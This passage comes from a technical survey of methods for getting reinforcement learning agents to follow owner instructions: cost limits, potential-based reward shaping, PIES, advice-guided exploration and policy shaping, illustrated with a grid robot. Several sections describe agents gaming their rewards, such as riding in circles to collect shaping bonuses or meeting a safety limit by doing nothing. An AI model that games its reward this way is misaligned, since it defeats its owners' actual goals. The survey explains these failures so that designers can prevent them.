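| PPOLag | ordinary multiplier update | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | controller of Stooke and colleagues | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | remaining allowance in the state | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | penalty that grows after violations | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | limit within a trust region | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 58% |

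The fixed penalty shows the all-or-nothing problem. A penalty of 1 led to an average cost of 1.0 for a walking humanoid but 418 on the hardest version of a block-pushing task. Tomilin and colleagues didn't tune the penalty for each task, but the main reason to use a limit is to avoid that tuning.

The percentages make some methods look worse than they are. All five of PPOPID's failures had costs between 25 and 27, whereas PPOSauté often had costs several times the limit. PPOSauté did poorly even though *Saute RL* reported low costs. Its results were very sensitive to the discount on its allowance. The agent ignored the limit under one setting and earned almost no reward on two of three tasks under another.

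The ranking by reward is less reliable. On the easiest block-pushing task, changing one ordinary PPO setting raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, above FOCOPS's 50, while their costs stayed close to the limit. An owner might therefore gain more from tuning the underlying learner than from switching to another constrained method.

### Violations, rare costs and robots that give up

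**Violations during training.** In the two-route example, the robot gets wet four times as often as the limit allows in its first six rounds. Agents also break limits during training in larger tasks. With the humanoid that had to stay under a speed limit, three of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked exceeded the cost limit during training, although all four obeyed it at the end. P3O, which won most often, also committed the most violations on nearly every task. PPOPID committed fewer than PPOLag on every task where either broke the limit, so its damping seems to help during training, even though PPOLag was more often under the limit at the end.

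Rare violations are hard to measure. If the robot enters the puddle once in 1,000 episodes, about 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no entry. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000. In most batches the robot then appears perfectly safe, and the multiplier falls. Occasionally a batch has a rate of 1%, a hundred times the limit, and the multiplier jumps. Larger batches help, but the rarer the harm, the more violations the robot has to commit before it can estimate the rate.

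Costs can also be very uneven across runs, because one violation often leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is still next to it and may hit it again. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) examines this problem when nobody can write down the cost and the system has to learn it from people's comparisons of pairs of runs. The usual statistical model ranks the runs correctly but underestimates the costs of the worst ones, so the expected cost appears to be under the limit when it isn't. The paper's method pushes the estimated cost of runs that people label unsafe further above the limit, which improved both safety and reward in the paper's tests.

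An agent can often satisfy a limit on violations by doing nothing. A grid robot that bumps into the wall for the whole episode never enters the puddle. On the hardest version of one CRAX task, a six-legged robot had to walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. Robots trained with five of the constrained methods earned a reward of about 0 at costs below 2, far under the limit of 25. The unconstrained robot earned 15.6 at a cost of 136. The robots from those five methods had evidently stopped walking. They may have fallen over, which ends the episode before much cost can build up.

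A likely cause is that the penalty for violations rises before the agent has learned the task. Roy and colleagues found that multipliers can become very large when a rule takes a long time to learn, which destabilises training. They rescale the multipliers so that they and the reward's weight always add up to 1. They also treat success at the main task as another requirement, so that doing nothing counts as a violation. Tomilin and colleagues got better results on some of their hardest tasks by training agents on easier versions first, though this didn't help on every task.

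### When to use a limit instead of a block

A limit suits an instruction that allows some violations. If the puddle contains water and a wet robot only needs drying, the owner may mean "at most 5% of episodes". A limit also suits harm that builds up over many moves, such as noise or energy use, where no single move needs blocking. It is often the only option when nobody has a model good enough to compute a shield, provided the agent can practise in a simulator.

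If the puddle contains acid, the owner should block the moves that lead into it. A limit of zero expresses the right goal, but the robot may have to fall into the puddle to learn to avoid it. With d = 0, the update can also raise the multiplier but never lower it, so the multiplier can't settle in the usual way.

Blocks and penalties can also be combined. The block prevents the harm, and a penalty for each attempt at a blocked move discourages the robot from trying again.

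Trained agents often end up slightly over the limit, so it makes sense to train with a stricter one. In the two-route example, lowering the limit from 5% to 4% reduces the reward only from 12.5 to 12.4. The owner should still test the final policy. If the true violation rate is 4%, it takes about 1,000 episodes to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

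## Turning an instruction into extra reward

Some instructions are tips rather than rules. Following "Head for the key first" helps the robot find its reward sooner, and ignoring it does little harm. Reward shaping, which gives the robot a little extra reward for following an instruction, suits a tip like this. The robot trains on R + F, where F is the extra reward, but its owner still judges it by R alone. In the plain grid, the robot gets no feedback until it first reaches the door. Extra reward can provide feedback from the first move, but the robot may then pursue the extra reward instead of the door.

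### Reward loops

Suppose the owner gives the grid robot a reward of 1 for each step towards the key until it picks the key up. The robot also gets 1 at the door, and an episode lasts at most 100 moves. A robot that fetches the key and goes to the door earns 3 + 1 = 4. A robot that steps up and down between the start and the cell above earns 1 on every second move, or 50 in total. Picking up the key would end these rewards, so the robot can earn far more by putting it off.

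*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998. They rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk, that a soccer robot's bonuses for getting the ball can add up to more than its reward for scoring.

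### Paying for the change in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids these loops. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the discounted change in that score:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the discount is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the key, the start has potential −3 and the cell above it has potential −2. Moving up earns −2 − (−3) = 1 and moving back down loses 1, so the loop earns 0.

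The proof that this is safe in general adds up the extra reward over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

Σ γᵏ [γΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), summing from k = 0 to T − 1

For every state sₖ between the first and the last, the move into it adds γᵏΦ(sₖ) and the move out of it subtracts the same amount, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. The last term is zero if the last state has potential 0, and it approaches zero if the run goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did.

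The same sum applies from any state onward, so the shaped action values are

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in state s loses the same amount, so the actions keep the same order. The best policy therefore stays the same, a property called policy invariance.

The condition on the last state is easy to miss, but breaking it can change the best policy. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the key everywhere, so the door and the start both have potential −3. A robot that finishes at the door gets no extra reward overall and ends with 1, while a robot that waits at the key until time runs out ends with 3. The designer can fix this by counting the final potential as 0 however the episode ends. Every episode then earns 3 extra, so going to the door (4) beats waiting at the key (3). Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*,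 warns that a potential learned during training won't meet this condition unless the designer imposes it.

With a discount below 1, a loop can earn extra reward and still be harmless. At γ = 0.9, a robot that bumps into the wall at the start earns 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 each time. If it does this forever, the discounted total is 3, the same as under every other policy.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other extra reward for moving between states, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still find another bonus that is safe there.

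Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can help the agent find that policy sooner, but it can also slow the agent down. Bahrpeyma cites research identifying settings where potential-based shaping makes performance much worse. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), proved that a learner with this extra reward makes the same updates as one whose table starts at Q(s, a) = Φ(s) instead of zero, and that the two behave identically if they choose actions greedily or ε-greedily. A fixed potential is therefore a first guess at the value of each state. A bad guess can slow learning because the robot has to unlearn it. If the guess is perfect, each step along a shortest route to the door earns a combined reward of 0 and every wasted move earns a negative one, so the robot can tell which moves are good from the immediate reward.

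### Rewarding milestones

"Fetch the key before the door" needs a potential on the product MDP, which records whether the robot has the key. One choice is:

- before the key: minus the moves to the key, minus 3 for the trip from the key to the door
- after the key: minus the moves to the door
- at the end of the episode: 0

The start has potential −6, and each of the six moves up the left wall and along the top earns 1.

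This potential encourages the right order but can't enforce it. Suppose the robot is next to the door without the key, where the potential is −5. Entering the door ends the episode at a potential of 0, so the robot immediately gets 5 points for breaking the instruction. Over the whole episode it collects 6 extra points, the same as a robot that follows the instruction. The owner therefore has to write the order into the original reward, by giving 1 for entering with the key and 0 for entering without it. The totals are then 7 with the key and 6 without it, so the best policy fetches the key.

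Early in training, though, the robot hasn't learned those totals. It gets 5 points for the door and 1 point for a step back towards the key. Adding 6 to the potential of every state except the final ones turns the 5 points into a loss of 1 and leaves the best policy unchanged. However, the robot then loses 5 points for entering the door with the key, not counting the owner's reward of 1. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning with neural networks.

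### Potentials for actions, and potentials that change

An owner may want to recommend an action instead of a place. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003) extends the potential to state-action pairs. This needs an extra step when the agent chooses its actions.

Suppose the owner recommends "go up" at the start by setting Φ(start, up) = 1 and every other potential to 0. With a discount of 1, going up earns 0 − 1 = −1, so the extra reward punishes the recommended move. The sum still telescopes, but to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. To undo this, the agent has to choose the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a). When the table is empty, "up" then scores 1 and the other moves score 0, so the agent initially prefers "up" but can learn otherwise from experience.

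*Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls advice "uniform" when every action in a state has the same potential and "nonuniform" otherwise. With uniform advice, adding the potential back doesn't change which action the agent chooses.

Potentials can also change during learning, for example when the owner has new information. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the proof still holds if the agent uses the same potential on leaving a state as it used on arriving there. Fading out the extra reward can break this condition. If the designer multiplies F by a weight that falls from 1 to 0.5 between two moves, the robot earns 1 for going up and loses only 0.5 for coming back, so it again gains reward from the loop. The designer has to apply the weight to the potential inside the formula instead, as γwₜ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₜΦ(s).

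The same problem can occur when a system saves old moves and learns from them repeatedly, as many do. If the software updates the potential of the state the agent entered but not of the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential is safer, but the reward then changes slightly whenever the potential does.

| Potential | Extra reward | What the designer must also do |
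|---|---|---|
| Φ(s) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | set final potentials to 0 |
| Φ(s, a) | γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) | the same, and add Φ(s, a) back when the agent chooses |
| Φₜ(s) | γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s) | set final potentials to 0, and use the same value on arrival and departure |
| Φₜ(s, a) | γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a) | all of the above, adding back the current Φₜ(s, a) |

The last row caused trouble in the research literature.

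### An attempt to make any advice safe

Most people would find it easier to say "1 point for every move right or down" than to design a potential. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a method that would accept any such rule and convert it automatically. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, works as follows:

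1. The owner writes the advice as a reward R†(s, a), such as 1 for moves right or down and 0 otherwise.
2. The agent learns a second table of action values, Φ, from the negative of that reward. It starts at zero.
3. After each move, the agent receives γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a) on top of the ordinary reward.

The minus sign makes the extra reward match the advice. Once Φ has converged, it satisfies Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), which is the extra reward the owner asked for.

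The first experiments included a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the bottom-right corner. An agent given the points for moving right and down directly got worse over time because it had found a reward loop, while an agent with the converted advice learned much faster than one without advice. In a second task, an agent had to keep a pole balanced on a cart for up to 10,000 steps. Over all of training, it averaged about 9,180 steps with the converted advice, 6,820 with the same advice given directly as reward and 3,120 with no advice, each at its best discount factor. Direct reward worked fairly well here because the task calls for a loop that keeps the pole up. In *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues also demonstrated a potential-based system that let people advise a game-playing agent while it learned.

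Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the method leaves the best policy unchanged. In their proof, they sum the extra reward from the first move of training onward and get −Φ₀(s, a). Because Φ starts at zero, they concluded that the agent could choose the action with the highest Q′ without adding anything back.

There is reason to doubt the method even before checking its proof. Once Φ has converged, the extra reward equals the original advice on average. Adding arbitrary advice directly to the reward can change the best policy, so this method can't preserve the best policy for all advice either.

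### Where the proof fails

Behboudian and colleagues found the error. The agent doesn't only evaluate actions at the first move of training. When it evaluates an action at a later time t, the sum starts at t and comes to −Φₜ(s, a), so

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

By then the advice has changed Φₜ, so it is no longer zero. Starting it at zero makes the claim true only for the very first action.

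Suppose an owner in the grid example gives bad advice by adding a reward of 1 for bumping into the wall at the start, and the robot always heads straight for the door after its first move. With γ = 0.9, going up is worth 0.59 and bumping 0.53. The robot learns an advice table with Φ = 0 for going up and −1 for bumping. The shaped values are then 0.59 for going up and 1.53 for bumping, so a robot that follows Q′ bumps into the wall. If it adds the current Φ back, the values return to 0.59 and 0.53, and it goes up.

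Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this in a 2 by 2 grid with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. Agents that added Φₜ back settled on the best policy, but agents using the original method never did, even with more exploration. The problem had not appeared in the earlier experiments because they used only good advice.

But the correction removes the benefit of good advice. In the same small grid, corrected agents with good advice learned more slowly than agents with no advice. This is because the correction at first makes the recommended move look worse than the others. Suppose the advice gives a reward of 1 for going up, both tables start at zero, and the learning rates are 0.5. The robot goes up. The potentials used to calculate the extra reward are still zero, so the extra reward is 0 and Q′ stays at 0, but Φ falls to −0.5. The next time the robot chooses, going up scores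 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the moves it hasn't tried score 0. The imbalance fades as both tables settle, but by then the advice is of little use.

### Keeping advice in a separate table

Behboudian and colleagues then stopped changing the reward. Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps two tables. Q learns from the ordinary reward alone, and W learns the long-term value of following the advice. The agent usually picks the action with the highest

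Q(s, a) + ξW(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. (The original version learns from negated advice and subtracts the result, which is equivalent.) With C = 100, the advice has half its weight after 50 episodes and none after 100. From then on, the agent is an ordinary learner whose values come only from the true reward, so it can reach the best policy under the usual conditions.

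In the 2 by 2 grid, PIES found the best policy despite bad advice and learned slightly faster with good advice. With good advice, it also learned faster than an unadvised agent in the 20 by 20 grid and the pole-balancing task.

Invariance is a weaker guarantee here than it is for a fixed potential, because PIES doesn't prevent reward loops while ξ is high. If the advice gives a reward for each step towards the key and nothing for steps away, W will favour walking back and forth, and the robot may do so until ξ drops. Someone also has to choose C. In the 2 by 2 grid, the researchers tried several values, then used C = 50 for good advice and C = 5 for bad advice. An owner who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way.

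*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the schedule with a choice before each episode between following the advice and following Q. Choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs is known as a bandit problem. Standard solutions assume that each option's average payoff stays the same, but Q starts out poor and improves, so a method that relies on early results may keep following mediocre advice.

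The researchers propose three rules for this choice:

- **Lazy PIES** picks either option with equal probability. Once the advice has a lower average return than Q, it drops the advice for good.
- **Racing PIES** also picks with equal probability, but it predicts future returns on the assumption that they never fall with practice. It drops the advice only when the most optimistic estimate for the advice is below the most pessimistic one for Q.
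- **UCB-PIES** picks the option with the higher optimistic estimate each time.

In one test, the advice led to a corner worth 5 points, while the goal was worth 100. A standard bandit method kept following the advice, but racing PIES and UCB-PIES both found the goal. When the advice pointed directly away from the goal, lazy PIES stopped following it almost immediately, and the other two recovered after being briefly misled. All three sped up learning when the advice was good. In pole balancing, UCB-PIES was the fastest, and it also helped an agent learn the video game Pong from screen images.

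The predictions used by racing PIES and UCB-PIES are based on the assumption that practising one option doesn't affect the other. This is doubtful, because following advice is meant to give Q better experience to learn from.

### Comparing the guarantees

Bahrpeyma's framework, published in August 2026, sorts methods by what they do to the reward and by the strongest guarantee that has survived scrutiny. A method may add to the reward, replace it, redistribute it over time or leave it alone. In the framework's terms, the methods for advice compare as follows:

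| Method | What it changes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed potential | adds to the reward | the best policy stays the same |
| Dynamic potential-based advice | adds to the reward | none (originally the same as above) |
| PIES | only the choice of action | the agent recovers the best policy once the advice fades |
| Learned weights | adds to the reward | none, but training checks the effect on the true reward |

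The last row is *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), which adjusts how strongly the extra reward counts according to whether it helps the agent earn more of the original reward. This can turn off harmful advice, but nobody has proved that it always does. Among the additive methods Bahrpeyma reviewed, none both tunes its extra reward by measured performance and provably keeps the best policy. The review isn't exhaustive and doesn't show that the combination is impossible. A designer could try to get both by tuning the potential, so that the extra reward always has the safe form.

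### Which instructions suit extra reward

Potential-based shaping works best for instructions that describe goals or milestones. "Go to the door" translates into a distance to the door, and "fetch the key first" into a potential on the product MDP. If the owner can describe good moves but not a potential, PIES is the safer choice.

An instruction can also state a preference, as long as the owner accepts that its effect may not last. "Keep to the left wall if you can" can influence which routes the robot tries first. But all 20 shortest routes to the door remain equally good under the original reward, so the robot may settle on any of them. An owner who wants the robot to keep to the wall after training, even when that earns less of the original reward, has to change the reward.

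Potential-based shaping is poorly suited to prohibitions because it doesn't change which policies are optimal. Suppose the puddle has potential −10 and every other cell has potential 0. With a discount of 1, the robot loses 10 when it steps in and gets 10 back when it steps out, so the wet routes end up as good as the dry ones. The robot also has to step into the puddle to discover the loss.

A potential of −10 on the four moves into the puddle does better at first. The robot adds the potential back when it chooses a move, so those four look bad before it has tried any of them. But while exploring, it still sometimes steps into the puddle at random. With a learning rate of 0.5, each such step halves the gap between the move's apparent value and its true value. The original reward has no penalty for the puddle, so after the robot has made the same move into it a few times, that move no longer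 looks bad.

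## Guiding choices while letting the agent overrule the instructor

Advice can leave the reward unchanged, as in PIES, and affect only what the robot explores first or how likely it is to choose each action. The robot can then learn from ordinary rewards that the advice is wrong. How soon it learns this depends on how strongly the advice steers it, because a robot that always obeys never sees what rewards the other actions would have brought.

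### Choosing what to explore first

R-MAX is a learning algorithm that builds a model of the environment. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and treats any state-action pair the agent hasn't tried often enough as if it earned the highest possible reward. In practice, the agent heads for the nearest such pair. Once the agent has tried every pair often enough, R-MAX computes the best policy from its model.

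Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, in *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), changed which untried move the agent heads for. A person writes advice in temporal logic, and software turns it into one or more automata. Suppose the grid robot's owner advises it to get the key, then go to the door, and to stay out of the puddle. The agent chooses its next destination as follows:

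1. **Find the useful edges.** An edge is a step from one automaton state to another, labelled with the facts that trigger it. It is useful if it leaves a state that isn't yet accepting, and if an accepting state can then be reached without coming back. At the start, the edge labelled "key" is useful. Once the robot has the key, the edge labelled "door" is useful too.
2. **Estimate distances.** The designer supplies a rough estimate of how many more moves each fact would take after a given action. In the paper's grids, this is the number of rows and columns to the object, minus 1 if the action points towards it and plus 1 if it doesn't. Walls don't count. At the start, three cells below the key, "up" gets 2 and every other move gets 4. If an edge needs several facts at once, the agent uses the largest estimate, and if any of several facts will do, the smallest.
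3. **Build the warning set.** This contains the actions that seem to leave an automaton with no edge to follow. To the left of the puddle, it contains "right".
4. **Pick a destination.** The agent heads for the untried move with the lowest estimate outside the warning set, and for the closest one if there is a tie. If only moves in the warning set remain, it picks among those in the same way.

If the robot ends up in the puddle anyway, the automaton returns to its previous state, so the robot still tries to avoid the puddle afterwards.

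The paper proves that the agent eventually finds an optimal policy, whatever the advice, if a given move in a given situation always has the same result. One try then shows exactly what a move does. The agent keeps heading for untried moves as long as it can reach any, and the advice affects only the order in which it tries them. In an earlier version, *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers also claimed a near-optimal result when the results of moves are uncertain. By 2018 they said only that they expected this, and called for further investigation.

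The same proof shows why this kind of advice can't replace a ban. The advice "Stay out of the puddle" postpones the moves into the puddle, but the robot still has to try them. By the time its model is complete, the robot has stepped into it at least four times, once from each side.

The experiments used grids with keys, doors, nails and holes. The agent lost 1 point per ordinary move, 10 for stepping on nails and 1,000 for falling into a hole, which ended the episode. Reaching the last door with a key earned 1,000. Ten random maps each had four rooms of 25 by 25 cells in a row. The researchers ran each kind of advice five times per map, for 50,000 training steps:

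| Advice | Typical result |
|---|---|
| None | never reached the last door |
| Get each key, then go to a door | fell into a hole before reaching its target |
| Avoid nails and holes | clearly better |
| Both | best, with or without further advice to collect cookies for small rewards |

The results were less favourable on a smaller map with a single door. Advised to get the key and go to the door, the agent soon learned to do so by the shortest route, which crossed the nails. It then improved slowly and reached the best policy later than R-MAX without advice. Advice only to get the key also delayed it. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a trade-off in which plain R-MAX completes its model quickly by exploring nearby areas first, while an advised agent goes to promising places first and has to return to the areas it skipped. The agent also recovered from deliberately bad advice to visit every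 nail. On a small map, even good advice can delay learning the best policy, but on a large map the agent may find nothing useful without advice.

### Advice about a reward that depends on history

Suppose the robot gets 1 point at the door only after picking up the key, but nobody has told it this rule and its state doesn't record whether it has picked up the key. A designer who knew the rule could supply a reward machine. In *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, Neider, Gaglione and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who knows only part of the rule. Their algorithm, AdvisoRL, infers the reward machine from experience and uses the designer's advice to narrow the search.

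Each piece of advice is an automaton that accepts the label sequences that might end in a positive reward and rejects those that can't. "There is nothing to earn until you've been to the key" is enough. The owner doesn't have to know the size of the reward or every step that leads to it. The algorithm then repeats this loop:

1. The agent learns with its current guess at the reward machine.
2. If the rewards in an episode contradict the guess, the program stores that episode.
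3. If the agent earned a positive reward after a sequence that the advice rejects, the program deletes that advice.
4. A solver searches for the smallest reward machine that reproduces all the stored episodes and fits the remaining advice. It tries one state, then two, and so on. The agent continues with the new machine.

The agent eventually learns an optimal policy with probability 1 if episodes are long enough. The required length is the larger of 2·M·(A + 1)·n and M·(A + 1)², where M is the number of states in the environment, A is the number in the true reward machine, and n is the number in the largest advice automaton. For the grid without floor colours, M = 16, A = 2 and n = 2, so episodes would need to last up to 192 moves for a task that takes six.

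In one test, an agent in an office had to visit place b, then d, then b again, then g. The advice listed some of these places in order. The table shows medians over 30 runs:

| Advice | Training steps | Time spent inferring the machine |
|---|---|---|
| none | 454,500 | 149.0 s |
| b | 307,500 | 13.9 s |
| b, d | 189,000 | 1.7 s |
| b, d, b | 144,000 | 0.7 s |
| b, d, b, g | 142,500 | 0.5 s |

Advice that named only the final place, g, reduced the number of training steps but made inference take longer. Neider and colleagues also report that the agent quickly discarded wrong advice, though they give no figures. The program deletes advice only after the agent has earned a reward that the advice ruled out, so wrong advice may remain for a long time if such a reward is hard to find.

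A second test, with a taxi, showed a different benefit of advice. The taxi's state didn't record whether the passenger was on board. Without advice, the solver stopped at the smallest machine that explained the rewards. That machine correctly gave a reward of 1 for delivering the passenger, but it gave the agent no memory of the pickup. The agent reached the best reward only with the two pieces of advice that mentioned the empty pickup point, because these made the machine record that the passenger had left that point.

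### Multiplying two sets of probabilities

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats feedback as evidence about which action is best, rather than as reward. For each action, the agent multiplies its own probability that the action is best by the probability derived from feedback, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The feedback consists of "right" and "wrong" labels on past actions. Let C be the probability that a label is correct. The paper's formula amounts to multiplying an action's weight by C/(1 − C) for each "right" label and dividing it by the same number for each "wrong" label. With C = 0.8, each label changes the weight by a factor of 4.

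Suppose the robot is to the left of the puddle and, for simplicity, has three possible actions:

| Action | Robot's own probability | Labels so far | Weight | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.2 | one "right" | 4 | 0.8 | 65.3% |
| Right, into the puddle | 0.5 | one "wrong" | 0.25 | 0.125 | 10.2% |
| Down | 0.3 | none | 1 | 0.3 | 24.5% |

The products add up to 1.225, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The two labels have turned the robot's most likely move into its least likely one. But if the robot later becomes 99% sure that moving right is best, with the remaining 1% split equally among the other moves, the same labels only lower that move's probability to about 91%. The robot can therefore overrule the instructor without a separate rule.

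If C = 0.5, every weight is 1 and the labels have no effect. If C is below 0.5, the labels count in reverse, which makes sense for an instructor who is usually wrong.

The researchers tested policy shaping with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored the reward collected over 300 episodes on a scale where 0 means no better than the same learner without feedback. When the teacher labelled every move correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, and turning the labels into extra reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher labelled half the moves and 80% of the labels were right, policy shaping scored 0.13 in Pac-Man and 0.22 in Frogger. A rival method that added a bonus to the value of praised actions when the agent chose a move scored 0.25 and 0.09.

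The agent also needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the feedback almost useless. An estimate of 1.0 helped slightly in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

The formula assumes that each state has only one best action. To keep this true in the tests, the researchers subtracted 10 points from any other action that was equally good. The assumption fails in the grid's starting state, where up and right are both best, so praise for one wrongly counts against the other.

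### Letting a policy-gradient learner take advice

Policy-gradient methods assume that the agent draws its actions from the policy it is learning. If a person overrides an action, that is no longer true and learning can fail. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) solves this by multiplying the agent's action probabilities by the person's advice inside the policy network. The agent draws its action from the resulting mixed policy and learns from that policy's gradient.

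Advice can be an order or a suggestion. An order gives one action a probability of 1 and the others 0. Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) show in *The Actor-Advisor* that the gradient is zero for a forced move, because changing the agent's own policy would leave the mixed probability at 1. The agent still learns from the moves that led to it.

This matters when the order is bad. In an example from the 2018 paper, one move earns 1 point and another leads to a second state, where the agent could earn 10 but the instructor always forces a move that loses 10. A policy-gradient agent learns to take the 1 point. Ordinary Q-learning keeps going to the second state because its update still uses the value of the 10-point move, which the agent can't choose. Taking the maximum only over permitted moves, as with an action mask, would correct this.

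Suggestions leave every action possible, but a strong one can be hard to overrule. Suppose there are two actions and the instructor puts 99% probability on the wrong one. If the agent puts 99% on the right one, it ends up choosing each half the time. It has to put 99.99% on the right one to choose it 99% of the time. A policy-gradient agent can reach that level, but an ε-greedy agent can't unless ε is extremely small. Even with ε = 0.001, it would choose the wrong action about 9% of the time.

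*The Actor-Advisor* describes how to weaken advice by adding 1 to each of the advisor's probabilities before multiplying. Even a certain advisor then gives its preferred action a weight of only 2, against 1 for each of the others. The researchers used this method to have a policy trained in one five-room grid advise a new agent in a similar grid with two doors moved. The advised agent learned much faster than one without advice, while an agent that started with the old policy as its own struggled to adjust.

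In the 2018 experiments, a simulated teacher advised an agent in another five-room grid on about 5% of its choices, or roughly 1,000 times over 1,000 episodes. The agent earned higher returns from early in training. About the same number of evaluations, with a penalty for each wrong choice, made no clear difference early on. In a second test, 700 pieces of advice led to a slightly better policy than 10,000 punishments.

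### How far to trust the instructor

Policy shaping needs someone to supply C, but in *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) let the agent infer the advisor's reliability from the suggestions. The advisor has an unknown quality λ and suggests action σ in state s with probability proportional to exp(λQ(s, σ)). In the paper's example, three actions have values 5, 4 and 3. An advisor with λ = 0 suggests each a third of the time. With λ = 1 the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and with λ = 5 the advisor almost always suggests the best action.

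Suppose the agent initially thinks λ = 0 and λ = 1 are equally likely. If the advisor suggests the best action, the probability that λ = 1 rises from 50% to about 67%, because that suggestion is twice as likely under λ = 1 (0.67) as under λ = 0 (one third). After three such suggestions in similar states, the probability that λ = 1 is about 89%. If the first suggestion is instead the worst action, it falls to about 21%.

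The researchers tested this in Tag, a game in which the agent has to catch an opponent it usually can't see. The agent considered five possible values of λ, from 0 to 10:

| Advisor | No advice | Obey every suggestion | Infer the advisor's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | −10.7 | −13.7 | −8.0 |
| λ = 2 | −10.7 | −7.7 | −5.0 |
| λ = 5 | −10.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 |

Even the weakest of these advisors helped an agent that gave its suggestions the right weight. If the advisor might get tired or lose a sensor, the agent can allow a small chance, such as 5%, that λ has changed at each step. The agent then reacted sooner when the advice got worse, but its estimates were less precise.

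However, Asmar and Kochenderfer assume that the agent knows how its environment works and can calculate Q before it meets the advisor, which an ordinary learner can't do. If the learner's Q table is all zeros, exp(λQ) is 1 for every action and every λ, so the learner can't infer anything about the advisor from a suggestion. It can judge the advisor only as it learns the task, and by then it needs the advice less.

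Alternatively, the instructor can say how sure they are. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) divide each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. The method combines these opinions with the agent's starting policy, and the agent then learns as usual. For a purely negative opinion with uncertainty u, an action's probability p becomes

p·u / (1 − p(1 − u))

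before rescaling. Suppose the owner says that the puddle is bad, with u = 0.5. In the cell to its left, the probability of moving right starts at 0.25 and becomes 0.125/0.875, or about 0.143. After rescaling, it is 16%, and each of the other three moves has 28%. If u = 1, nothing changes. If u = 0, the formula gives zero, so a completely certain opinion is no longer advice but a ban.

The experiment used a frozen lake of 12 by 12 cells, about a fifth of them holes, and ran for 10,000 episodes. Each successful crossing earned 1 point. Unadvised agents earned 607 points on average. One person's advice on 10% of the cells raised this to 8,908 at u = 0, 4,727 at u = 0.4 and 1,908 at u = 0.8.

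These results show how much stated doubt reduces the benefit of good advice, but not how much it protects an agent from bad advice, which is the main reason to ask advisors how unsure they are. People may also find it hard to put a number on their doubt, so Dagenais and David suggest calculating it, for example from the distance between the advisor and the cell the advice is about.

### Reusing advice and asking for more

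An agent can store advice and reuse it in similar states, as the agent in the transport task did until its own estimates settled. In large environments, it is hard to decide which states count as similar, because exact matches almost never occur and grouping states into a few clusters puts very different situations together.

In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) train a neural network to summarise the last 16 states so that situations where a teacher acted alike get similar summaries. When no advice is available, the agent compares its current summary with the stored ones. It takes up to five close matches and combines their actions by majority vote, or by averaging if actions are continuous. If the actions differ too much, the agent doesn't use them. The probability of reusing advice starts at 80% and declines.

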